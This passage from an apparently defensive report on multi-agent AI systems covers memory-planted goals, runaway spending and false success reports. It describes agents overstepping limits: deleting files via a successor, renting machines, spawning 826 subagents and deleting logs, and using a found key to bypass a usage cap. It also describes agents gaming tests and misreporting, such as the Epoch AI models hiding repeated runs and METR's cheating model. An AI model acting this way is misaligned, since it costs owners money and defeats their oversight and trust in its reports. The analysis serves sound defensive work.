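The warning that worked for Papadopoulos and colleagues is easy to add, but agents that distrust each other may also reject useful messages. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated teams in which an attacker had taken over one agent. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, defences that reduced the attack's spread could also impair cooperation. An operator should therefore rerun some ordinary tasks after adding a warning.

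Recording the source of each claim helps agents recognise that four reports all come from one customer comment. It also lets the operator find every record changed because of that comment. But an authentic source can still be wrong, like the lying scout in the previous section. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* recommends also tracking what each agent has been exposed to, since its messages may not show what influenced it.

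A source label is less useful when the agent wrote the harmful note itself. Das and colleagues gave an agent an unwanted goal that it could not carry out in its current session. In one scenario, the goal was to delete a folder with the only copy of a team's manuals. The agent had no permission to delete files, so it left a note in its memory. A later agent, which had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete, read the note and deleted the folder.

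Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal explicitly, and in 18% when they described only what the first agent valued. The explicit instructions sometimes implied that the goal should carry over to later sessions, so the 18% is a better guide to what an agent might do without such hints.

Das and colleagues also compared ways of limiting what agents could write to memory, testing each on the same 156 combinations of scenario and model. Without a defence, the later agent carried out the goal in 71% of runs. When a language model reviewed each note before the harness stored it, the rate fell to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced the rate to 11%, but the first agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions.

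Limits on what agents can write therefore have to cover everything a later agent might read. The strictest limit should apply to the files the harness loads as instructions, since messages in *Mind Viruses* spread best from those files. At the mail-order firm, the agents could have read-only access to their instruction files and put proposed memory notes in a queue for someone to approve. The harness could delete their working files at the end of each job.

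Quarantine stops affected agents from passing anything on, which reduces the number of rounds in the calculation. The operator should stop all suspected agents at the same time, because one that keeps running can reinfect those that have restarted. Before restarting them, the operator has to restore their memory and shared files to versions from before the planted text arrived, or the agents will load it again.

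Quarantine also requires knowing every path between the agents. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents. They were able to pass three pieces of text from one to the other because both environments had joined the same network. The researchers supplied the network address themselves, so the test does not show that agents would find this path. Switching off the receiving environment's network closed the path and left its local tools working.

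A firm can do all this only with agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, one organisation runs all the agents and can act on every one. In the second, several organisations run them under shared rules, and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. If an infected agent belongs to a supplier, the mail-order firm can refuse the agent's messages and clean its own files, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to stop the agent from infecting others.

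## Runaway resource use and the limits that stop it

An ordinary instruction can multiply the work of a team of agents, just as a planted one can. Agents told to finish a job usually keep trying, and every attempt uses tokens, machine time or money. Runaway use typically starts in one of four ways: an agent retries a failing action, agents keep replying to each other, subagents start more subagents, or many agents compete for a resource that only a few can have.

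### Retries without a stopping condition

Retrying an action makes sense if the problem may go away by itself, as when a server is briefly overloaded, but not if the action will fail the same way every time. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells such a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. A financial company used an AI agent to resolve irregularities in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value in a record, and the tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it had permission to change the company's billing databases.

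The company had only one agent on the job, and nobody had attacked it. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also attributes the bill to a single agent.

Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second. A model that waits for each result before choosing its next step rarely works that fast, so the agent probably made calls in parallel or ran a program that made them. Because a limit on the model's rounds of reasoning could have left most of these calls uncounted, the harness has to count the calls themselves.

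Retries multiply when several parts of a system each retry failed requests. Suppose a tool makes four attempts before it returns an error, an agent calls the tool four times before giving up, and the orchestrator gives the job to four agents in turn. The failing service receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests, even though each part has a limit of four attempts.

An agent can also repeat an action that partly succeeds. In May 2026, an operator asked an agent to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes the case from the network members' side. The operator had given the agent full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, and the agent planned to scan the network from five machines with 48 processors each. According to InfoQ's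 *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it then applied the same setup file repeatedly, creating another set of machines each time. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that it did this after running into errors.

The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

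A single agent seems to have rented all the machines. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, a Korean summary of Lan Tian's post, mentions a subagent, but that subagent took part in the network's chat. Members of the network also deliberately gave the agent pointless work to raise its costs, so the repeated deployments may not explain the whole bill.

The agent's AWS key was due to expire the following week, which would have stopped the agent from renting more machines but left the existing ones running.

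A limit also fails if its count keeps resetting before the limit is reached. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user of the coding agent Codex reports a session with 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no result. The user suspects that the program was stuck in a loop of restarting and summarising its context. The session averaged about 330 calls per restart, so a limit of 1,000 calls that reset at each restart might never have been reached.

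Scheduled jobs have the same weakness. The mail-order firm's address agent runs every five minutes, makes one attempt and ends its session normally, so no limit on a single session will stop it. If the harness counted failures across sessions and cancelled the job after twelve in a row, the retries would end within an hour and use about 240,000 tokens in total, instead of 5.8 million a day.

### Agents that answer each other

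A conversation between agents has no natural end if every message calls for a reply, as in the hour-long relay in the laboratory test. Its cost grows faster than the number of messages because the model reads the whole conversation again at each turn. If the transcript grows by 500 tokens a turn, the agents read this many tokens over *n* turns:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

| Turns | Tokens written | Tokens read |
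|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 0.6 million |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| 200 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 400 | 200,000 | 40 million |

Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the amount of text the agents read. The same happens when a single agent works through a long task in one session.

Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, and harnesses commonly summarise a context that has become too long. These features reduce the cost of a conversation but don't end it. The harness could end it by attaching a counter to the first message and subtracting one for every reply. When the counter reaches zero, the harness would stop delivering replies and refer the matter to the orchestrator or a person. Agents also need a way to mark a message as requiring no answer.

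### Subagents that start subagents

If each agent starts five subagents, down to a depth of four, the team has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. Four in five of them are at the lowest level, so reducing the depth by one cuts the team to 156. If each agent starts three subagents instead of five, a depth of four gives 121 agents.

Real agents start varying numbers of subagents. If each agent starts *m* others on average, and *m* is below 1, the expected total number of agents, including the first, is 1/(1 − *m*), the same formula as for a self-copying instruction. When *m* is 0.9, the expected total is 10 agents. When *m* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

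A few test runs may not reveal how close a team is to that point. Suppose each agent has a 45% chance of starting two subagents and otherwise starts none, so *m* is 0.9. In 55% of runs, the first agent starts no subagents, and the operator sees only one agent. If the chance rises to 60%, perhaps because the tasks have become harder, *m* rises to 1.2, and one run in three would never end on its own.

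Each new agent may also use many tokens before it does any work. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another post about Codex, says that subagents receive a copy of everything in the parent's context. If the first agent's context holds 100,000 tokens and all 780 subagents in the example copy it, the team reads 78 million tokens before starting work. The user who wrote the post tells the agent to copy nothing by default and forbids subagents from starting others unless the user asks for it. But the model may not always follow these instructions.

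In the most expensive reported case, described in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), a user asked Codex on 10 July 2026 to check part of a user interface. Codex created 826 child tasks at an estimated cost of $78,000, or about $94 each. The work spread from the interface to the login system, security audits and release preparations. Codex also switched, without asking, to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in its "Ultra" mode, which *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) describes as making aggressive use of subagents. In Willison's test, this mode built a better game from one prompt than a rival model had, so heavy use of subagents can also be worth paying for.

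The evidence for the $78,000 case is weaker than for the two bills above. The amount is an estimate, and the agent deleted most of its logs. Cross is also not always reliable. The article on DN42 mistakes Lan Tian, who only wrote about that case, for the agent's operator. The token figures are also hard to interpret. According to Cross, 104 of the child tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens. Even if those tasks accounted for the full $78,000, the price would be only 53 cents per million tokens. The count probably includes a lot of text that the agents reread at a discount, or counts some text more than once.

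Cross blames the lack of a limit on depth or on the number of steps. A depth limit helps if subagents start their own subagents, but it would not have helped if the first agent started all 826 tasks itself. The harness also needs a limit on the total number of agents in a job. A limit of 20 would have stopped this run at about $1,900, if each task cost roughly the same amount.

### Many agents competing for one resource

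In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, described in the first section, agents flooded a queue that had a limited number of places. Each of their background programs sent 30 requests a second, or 108,000 an hour. In the run with 117 accepted jobs, the queue received about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

An agent that requests a place more often may improve its chance of getting the next free one. But the number of places stays the same, so if every agent does this, none of them gains anything. Agents that run the same model are especially likely to choose the same tactic. Anthropic suggests giving them a central forum for agreeing on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

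Agents can also compete without end because their goals conflict. Anthropic gave three agents access to the same server and told each to translate its software into a different programming language, so only one could succeed. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and some wrote programs that repeatedly searched for competing processes and stopped them.

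The result depended strongly on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unresolved after four hours. A spending limit would cap the cost of such a conflict but would not resolve it. The operator could prevent much of it by letting only one agent change the server at a time and having an orchestrator compare the agents' instructions before they start.

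### High costs behind a correct answer

A runaway agent can still complete its task correctly, and the correct answer can hide a great deal of waste. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tampered with a single agent's tools in a simulator so that the tools led it through many long, unnecessary calls before giving it the correct result. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack increased the number of tokens the agent wrote by a factor of 66 to 658.

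The agent still completed nearly as many tasks as usual. In one set of tasks with Llama 3.3, 96.2% of the attacked runs both used far more tokens and reached the right answer, compared with a success rate of 98.1% without the attack. Prompt filters and monitors that checked the outputs or the sequence of steps rarely detected the attack.

The factor of 658 is large partly because normal use was so small. The agent wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per task instead of 87. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one task would cost 57 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent, and 10,000 tasks would cost about $5,700 instead of $9. These figures leave out what the agent had to reread at each turn. The attack also used up to 74% of the memory that holds the models' working context, so other users on shared hardware would suffer too.

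The experiment capped each reply at 16,384 tokens, but an agent that may send any number of replies can still write any number of tokens. An operator could instead record how many calls a tool normally needs and stop a task that makes, say, ten times as many.

### Why alerts are not enough

An alert only tells someone that spending has passed a certain level. The money spent after that point depends on how fast the agents are spending and how long the response takes:

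extra cost = spending rate × (delay of the alert + time until someone stops the agents)

The alert can be very late. According to InfoQ, AWS budget tools use billing data that lags up to 24 hours behind actual use. This table compares the average spending rates of three cases. The mail-order example assumes a price of $3 per million tokens.

| Case | Spending rate | Cost of a 30-minute delay | Cost of a 24-hour delay |
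|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $833 a minute | $25,000 | $1.2 million |
| DN42 scan | $272 an hour | $136 | $6,531 |
| Mail-order address retries | $17 a day | $0.36 | $17 |

The accounting agent ran for less than an hour, so its last figure is a projection of the cost of a full day at the same rate. An alert the next morning is soon enough for the address retries. An alert within half an hour would have prevented most of the bill for the DN42 scan, but would have been far too slow for the accounting agent.

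Alerts on actions arrive sooner than alerts on costs. InfoQ points out that AWS records a request for a new machine within minutes, while the cost can take up to a day to appear in the billing data. Better still, the operator can have AWS block requests for large machines from the agent's account. In the DN42 case, the request for the first 48-processor machine would then have failed and cost nothing.

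Some settings that look like hard limits act only as alerts. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer describes dividing an analysis of images and videos among ten Codex sessions on a fixed-price subscription. When one session reached the subscription's usage limit, it wrote programs that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key from a settings file in the session's working folder. The programs made 1,917 requests and used 62 million tokens in one day in July 2026, costing about $453. They also used Google's paid service, for an amount the developer could not separate from other use.

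The developer had set a monthly limit of $600 with OpenAI, but the bill for July came to $812. Separate programs had made the calls, so they did not appear in Codex's own request log. The developer found them on the billing page.

The session would have stopped at the end of its assigned batch, so this was not runaway use in the strict sense. But it shows how an agent can treat a limit as an obstacle to get around. The session's instructions were to keep working until the batch was complete, and they ruled out only the website version of ChatGPT. Nobody had told it not to use the paid service, and it had a working key.

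A limit on the whole organisation is also poorly suited to controlling a single job. Apart from the session's $453, the month's bill came to about $359. Even a working $600 limit would have let the session spend at least $241 before cutting off the whole organisation. The developer recommends separate keys, each with its own budget, and keeping keys where agents cannot read them.

Stolen keys have caused similar bills with no agent involved. InfoQ reported that attackers ran up $14,000 in AWS charges in one day at an agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware reported an $18,000 Google Cloud bill for a customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. Operators should therefore test a spending limit before relying on it, for example by setting it to $5 on a spare key and trying to spend $10.

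### Limits that stop the work

A hard limit must stop an action before it happens, and the agent must be unable to change or avoid the limit. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is therefore not a hard limit. The harness can enforce most of the limits in this table, and the provider enforces the last one.

| Limit | Useful against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls per job | An agent that loops | A few very expensive calls, or calls made by programs outside the harness |
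| Repeated calls | Retries of the same failing action | Attempts that differ slightly each time |
| Time | Slow loops, hanging programs and forgotten jobs | Fast loops that spend a lot within minutes |
| Depth and total number of agents | Subagents that start subagents | A small team that never stops |
| Spending per key | Anything that bills through that key | Other keys, other providers and the firm's own machines |

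No single limit covers every case, but other limits can close each gap in the table. The limits should apply to the whole job, including restarts, scheduled sessions and background programs. A background program needs its own time limit because it may keep running after the agent that started it has finished. The two endless programs in the laboratory test would have stopped if the harness had limited every new program to one hour.

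The harness can detect repeated calls by comparing each call's tool and inputs with those of earlier calls. Two identical failures may be chance, but after the third, the harness should refuse further attempts and tell the agent why. It also needs to recognise repeated failures on the same record or machine when the inputs differ, since an agent searching for a solution will vary them. Some work legitimately repeats the same call, such as checking whether a long calculation has finished. Those calls need a deadline and a longer wait between attempts.

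### Which limit would have stopped the accounting agent

The accounting agent's figures show how much the choice of limit matters. If it made 15,000 calls at a steady rate over one hour, it made about 4.2 calls a second at $3.33 each. The limits would then have taken effect at these points:

| Limit | Time until it stops the agent | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failed attempts on one record | Under 1 second | 3 | $10 |
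| $500 for the job | 36 seconds | 150 | $500 |
| 200 calls | 48 seconds | 200 | $667 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2,500 | $8,333 |
| Alert, and a person who acts within 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 7,500 | $25,000 |

The first limit is by far the cheapest, and it lets the agent carry on with the other records, because the harness would set the faulty one aside for a person. But this only works if the harness can tell that all the attempts concern the same record, so the company would also need the $500 limit in case it can't.

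These limits might not have protected the live transactions, because a single wrong entry can do harm. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose changes, which a person or a second check then applies. The loop would then still have wasted some calls, but it could not have changed the accounts.

### Budgets that subagents inherit

Limits on individual agents add up. If each of the 781 agents in the earlier example may spend $5, the team may spend $3,905. The harness can keep the total fixed by deducting each subagent's allowance from that of the agent that starts it.

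Suppose the orchestrator has $100. It starts five subagents with $12 each and keeps $40. A subagent that needs help must pay for it out of its $12, and when a subagent finishes, any unspent money returns to its parent. The team cannot spend more than $100, however many agents it starts. The same method works for tokens and for the number of agents. For time, no subagent may have a later deadline than its parent.

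Inherited budgets also limit how many levels of subagents a team can have. If the first agent has $100, and every agent keeps half of its allowance and divides the rest equally among five subagents, each subagent receives a tenth of what its parent had. That is $10 at the first level of subagents, $1 at the second and 10 cents at the third, where an agent can do little useful work. If the harness does not start agents with less than $1, the team stops growing at the second level, with 31 agents including the first.

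Agents that work in parallel can still overspend, even if the harness checks the balance before each call. Suppose $10 is left and twenty subagents each request a $2 call at the same moment. If the harness checks every request against the balance before deducting any of the others, it approves all twenty and the team spends $40. The harness should therefore reserve the maximum cost of a call before sending it, then return the unused part afterwards. It can calculate that maximum from the length of the context and the cap on the length of a reply, so the cap is useful here even though it doesn't limit total spending.

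This bound applies only to spending that the harness controls. It would not have covered the Codex session with the $453 bill, because that session's programs used a key that the harness did not manage. If all paid calls go through a single service that holds the keys, that service can deduct everything an agent spends from its budget. None of the reported cases tested inherited budgets, so their effect on the quality of a team's work is unknown. An orchestrator may well allocate too little to the hardest part of a job.

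### Waiting rules for shared queues

The job queue needed a different kind of limit, because each request used few resources and the damage came from their number. A common remedy is for each agent to wait longer after every refusal. If an agent waits one second after the first refusal and doubles the wait each time, up to 256 seconds, it sends 22 requests in the first hour instead of 108,000.

The harness should also vary each wait randomly, for example by up to 50% in either direction. Otherwise, agents that run the same model and are refused at the same moment would all retry together, overloading the queue for a second and leaving it idle for the next four minutes.

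An agent that ignored the rule to wait before asking again would gain an advantage over those that followed it, so the system must enforce the rule. The queue could reject requests that arrive too early. It could also give each agent a numbered place and notify it when its turn comes, so asking again would bring no benefit. Randomised waiting also reduces the load on a queue, but it doesn't give the agents a fair order as numbered places do.

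### A central halt

Sometimes a person can see that a team has gone wrong before it reaches any limit, and needs to stop all of it at once. Stopping the agents one by one may fail, because an orchestrator can mistake a stopped subagent for one that has crashed and start a replacement. A safer order is:

1. Block new agents and new paid calls, most simply by withdrawing the keys that the whole team uses.
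2. Cancel the scheduled jobs, then stop the running agents and the programs they started.
3. Shut down any machines the agents have rented.
4. Watch the providers' usage figures to confirm that nothing is still running.

The third step would have been essential in the DN42 case, because rented machines cost money even when no agent is using them. The harness should therefore immediately record everything an agent starts or rents. The list may be hard to reconstruct later, especially if the agent has deleted its logs, as in the $78,000 case.

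A halt order may fail to reach some agents. The operator can prepare for this by giving agents permissions that expire after ten minutes unless a separate program renews them. If the operator stops the renewals, or the connection breaks, every agent loses its permissions within ten minutes. Long-running work then depends on the renewal program, so a fault in that program would also stop useful jobs.

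### When a limit stops useful work

High spending does not prove that something has gone wrong. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose AI coding cost about $43,000 a day, nearly as much as the accounting agent's entire run. In a customer story published by OpenAI, the software company Asana used up to four parallel agents to remove an outdated testing tool from its code. The work took two weeks and cost about $12,000. Asana had expected its previous plan to take at least five years and cost roughly $6 million. Companies choose their best results for such stories, but even a much smaller saving would have justified the bill. A $5,000 spending limit would have stopped the job less than halfway through.

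An engineer checked the progress of Asana's agents twice a day and reviewed every change they proposed. A harness can automate part of this oversight by linking the resource limit to progress. For example, it might pause a programming team that has spent $500 since its last accepted change. The accounting agent would have reached such a limit in its first minute, while a productive team could continue for weeks.

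The cost of an unnecessary stop depends mainly on whether the job can resume. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 jobs, and ten of them get into loops that would each cost $2,000 before anyone noticed. Fifty of the useful jobs need more than $50, and ten of those need more than $100. Each time a limit stops a job, a person spends $10 worth of time deciding whether to let it continue. The table includes the cost of the loops, these decisions and any work that useful jobs have to repeat.

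| Limit per job | Cost if stopped jobs can continue | Cost if they have to start again |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 | $1,200 | $2,200 |
| $50 | $1,100 | $3,600 |

Either limit is far better than none. The choice between $50 and $100 hardly matters if jobs can continue where they stopped, but if they have to start again, the lower limit is worse because it throws away the work of 50 useful jobs instead of ten. An operator who is unsure where to set a limit should first make sure that agents save their progress.

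The harness can warn an agent when it has used about 80% of its allowance and reserve the rest for an orderly stop. The agent can then save its files, finish or undo any half-made change and list what remains. At the mail-order firm, stopping in the middle of a merge could leave a customer's orders split between two records. The harness should apply each merge completely or not at all, so that even an immediate halt leaves the database usable.

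A person who lets a job continue should approve a fixed amount of additional spending. In the forum discussion of the $453 bill, the developer and another user both favoured this over a yes-or-no prompt, which people soon learn to click through. A fixed amount limits how much a careless approval can cost.

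## Why agents report success when the task has failed

A spending limit can stop a team of agents, but it doesn't show whether the team did its job. Most owners find out from the final report. This table gives five reasons the mail-order firm's address agent might report that all 12,000 addresses are current when they aren't.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The action failed silently | The database accepted the update, changed no records and returned no error message. |
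| The agent checked the wrong thing | The agent looked up some of the new addresses in a test copy of the database. |
| The agent did part of the work | The agent updated 9,000 customers and never returned to the rest. |
| The agent invented a result | The agent never ran the update but wrote a plausible account of one. |
| The agent left out a failure it knew about | The agent saw 3,000 requests fail and didn't mention them. |

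The causes need different remedies. If the database returned the number of changed records, a careful agent would notice a silent failure. But this would not help the firm if the agent saw the number and left it out of its report.

### Failures without an error message

Many programs print a message only when something goes wrong, so people can easily mistake silence for success. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found several silent failures in the software that grades agents. On one public leaderboard, a general-purpose agent appeared to trail a program built for an airline customer-service test by 13 percentage points. The agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the software scored only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest, the overall gap disappeared. In another case,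 a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error.

These faults made agents look worse than they were. But an agent that had run the same software would have reported the wrong scores without any deception.

An agent can also check the wrong thing, as when Ash reset its own mail program and announced that an email on the provider's server was gone. Or it can accept someone's account of a system without looking at the system. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, found the second weakness when they tested single agents with a language model playing a difficult customer. The researchers repeatedly changed the customer's manner to make the agent fail more often, but kept the customer's goal and the facts of the case the same so the agent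 could still solve the task.

In 54 telephone-company tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three attempts at 70% of the tasks when the customer was ordinary and 35% when the customer was difficult. Average scores were lower with the difficult customer for each of seven models on each of four kinds of task. The median drop across these 28 combinations was 23 points.

The researchers then examined 139 pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4 had succeeded with the ordinary customer but failed with the difficult one on the same task. When customers gave little information or didn't correct the agent's wrong assumptions, the agent often trusted reports without verifying them. For example, an agent might believe a customer who says that mobile data is on when it is off. If the agent then closes the case, it reports a repair that never happened, even though it didn't make anything up.

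The comparison shows which behaviours and failures occurred together, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. The drops are also larger than an ordinary customer would cause, because the researchers searched for customers who made the agent fail. On the telephone tasks, the drop shrank from 25 points to less than 5 when a different model played the same difficult customer. The study also counts failed tasks, and the agent may not have reported all of them as successes.

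An orchestrator is in a similar position to these agents whenever a subagent tells it that a job is done.

### Part of the work reported as the whole

*AI Agents Lie About Being Done* (Hinshelwood, 2026) describes an agent that reported every task complete when half of the tests it should have written were missing. Hinshelwood considers the word "lie" less important than the arrangement that allowed the false report, in which only the agent had judged whether the work was finished.

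An agent can stop before a task is finished without claiming to have finished it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide from November 2026, warns that the model sometimes ends its turn too early on long tasks. The model may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Its message can be honest, but the system still reports false success if the harness marks the task as done whenever a turn ends.

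Teams of agents are especially exposed to early stopping. The model stops early more often at low and medium effort, the settings that make it think less and use fewer tokens, and the guide recommends low effort for fast subagents. An operator who follows that advice to save money should also add the guide's instruction to finish the whole task, and have the harness record "stopped" and "finished" as separate outcomes.

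An agent sometimes finishes its work but reports only part of it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's final message may cover only the last step of a long task. If the address agent works through twelve batches and its last message describes only the twelfth, which succeeded, the orchestrator may not learn that the fourth failed.

Warnings about limits can lead agents to cut their work short. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model occasionally trimmed its own work or offered to hand it over in very long sessions, most often when the harness showed how many tokens remained. A harness that warns agents near the end of a budget, as suggested in the previous section, should therefore warn them once instead of showing a countdown, and require them to list unfinished items.

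### Overstated results at Epoch AI

An experiment by Epoch AI, a research institute, provides a clear recent example of agents leaving out something they knew. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each worked alone to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent research paper that neither model had seen.

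GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Yet both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded.

When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs makes the method look better than it is. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up at all.

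Repeating runs can raise the best score even when a method has no effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the true score, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many runs there were. If there were twenty, for instance, they can compare the result with the best of twenty runs of the old method.

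The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". That makes them harder to catch than Ash's claim about the deleted email, because someone could confirm many of their sentences and still get the wrong impression.

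The experiment's two write-ups on one research problem are too few to establish a general rate. Newer models did not fully solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it based its method on the human one, which it had apparently memorised in training, and did not disclose this.

### Telling error from deception

A false report is an error if the agent believed it, meaning that nothing in its context contradicted the claim, and deceptive if the agent had contrary evidence, used it in its reasoning and wrote the report to make the reader believe something else. The trace can often show whether the agent had contrary evidence. If the database returned no error and no count of changed records, the address agent could not have known from that result that the update had failed.

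Intent is harder to establish. Epoch AI had unusually good evidence, because the agents described the repeats in their reasoning as a way to inflate scores. Even so, Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

An agent may learn a fact during a long job but no longer have it in its context when it writes the report. It may also have the fact but misjudge what the reader needs. The model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what led to its output, so it could have planned to deceive even if no such plan appears there.

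An operator who has saved the run can narrow down the explanations:

1. Restart the agent just before the final report, with the missing fact restated in its context, and have it write the report again several times. If the fact now appears, the agent had probably lost track of it.

2. If the fact is still missing, ask the agent about it directly. A truthful answer suggests that the agent did not think the fact worth including, or left it out because nobody asked. That still makes the original report unreliable.

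3. If the agent denies the fact while the evidence is in its context, forgetting no longer explains the false statement. This is the strongest evidence of deception that most operators could obtain, though a model can also misread what is in front of it.

In the laboratory test, Ash and Jarvis both corrected wrong or incomplete reports about emails when someone asked them to look again, which suggests error more than concealment. Operators don't need to know which it was before they act, because it is unsafe either way to rely on a report that nobody has checked against the state of the environment.

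### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The grader may be a set of tests, another model or a person. If the grader scores work that only looks finished as highly as finished work, training reinforces both.

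The pressure to report false success is greatest on tasks the model can't do. Suppose a false claim of success scores 1 if the grader misses it and −*L* if the grader catches it, while admitting failure scores *h*. If the grader catches a share *c* of false claims, a false claim scores (1 − *c*) − *cL* on average. Admitting failure scores better only if *c* is greater than (1 − *h*)/(1 + *L*).

| Score for admitting failure | Score for a false claim that the grader catches | Share the grader must catch |
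|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Honesty never scores better |
| 0.3 | 0 | More than 70% |
| 0 | −1 | More than 50% |
| 0.3 | −1 | More than 35% |

A simple pass-or-fail grader gives no reward for admitting failure. Even if it catches 95% of false claims of success, it still rewards the other 5%. Giving some reward for an honest admission changes this, but too much would teach the model to give up on tasks it could have completed. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training only has to make one kind of report more common than another.

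An evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fits this account. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

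Passing tests through such an exploit naturally leads to a false completion report, because the tests pass but the software doesn't do what the owner wanted. But METR measured cheating, not false statements, and didn't compare versions of the model with different training. It also notes that the wording of the test's instructions can affect the cheating rate. The result is therefore consistent with a harmful effect of training, but we can't tell from it how large that effect is. OpenAI, which makes the model, had to approve METR's post before publication.

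### How a report gains certainty on its way up a team

In a team, a subagent's report passes through at least one more summary before the owner reads it. Suppose the mail-order firm's orchestrator divides the customers among three address agents, each with 4,000 customers, and the third one finds that the postal service is slow:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Third agent's working notes | 3,700 addresses updated, 300 requests timed out, and no check yet against the live database |
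| Third agent's report | Addresses updated, with a few timeouts |
| Orchestrator's notes | Batch 3 done |
| Report to the firm | All 12,000 customer addresses are now current |

In this invented example, each summary keeps the main point and drops a detail that seemed minor, but no agent makes up a result. The orchestrator could not restore the number 300 because it never received it.

The final report should be less certain than the agents' individual reports. If each of the three agents is 90% sure that its batch is correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three batches are correct is 0.9³, or about 73%. An honest summary would include a warning that at least one batch may well contain mistakes, whereas "All addresses are current" expresses more certainty than any of the agents reported.

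Epoch AI's transcripts show the same loss within one agent. Fable 5 gave a frank account of its repeated runs, but its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and only for some measures. An orchestrator that received only the write-up would have had no reason to doubt the scores on the other measures, and its own summary would probably have been even shorter.

In documented team cases, other agents then act on the claim, as they did with the non-existent contact list in the AI Village and Ash's supposed deletion of the secret.

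The harness can also lose qualifications when it summarises a context that has become too long. Anthropic warns that summaries written by Fable 5.1 may drop constraints, decisions or exact details unless the instructions specify what to keep. It recommends instructing the model to preserve problems that came up, anything still open, and exact numbers, while allowing it to reduce its own explanations to their conclusions. The model could then shorten "this probably worked" to "this worked" unless it recognises the doubt as an open question.

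A simple precaution is to have each subagent record the essential facts in four fields instead of in prose, giving the number of items assigned, changed, failed and not checked. The harness would then add up the numbers and attach the totals to the final report, where no agent could rewrite them. In the example, the firm would see at least 300 failures next to the sentence about 12,000 current addresses. Agents could still enter wrong numbers, but an empty field is easier to notice than a qualification left out of a sentence.

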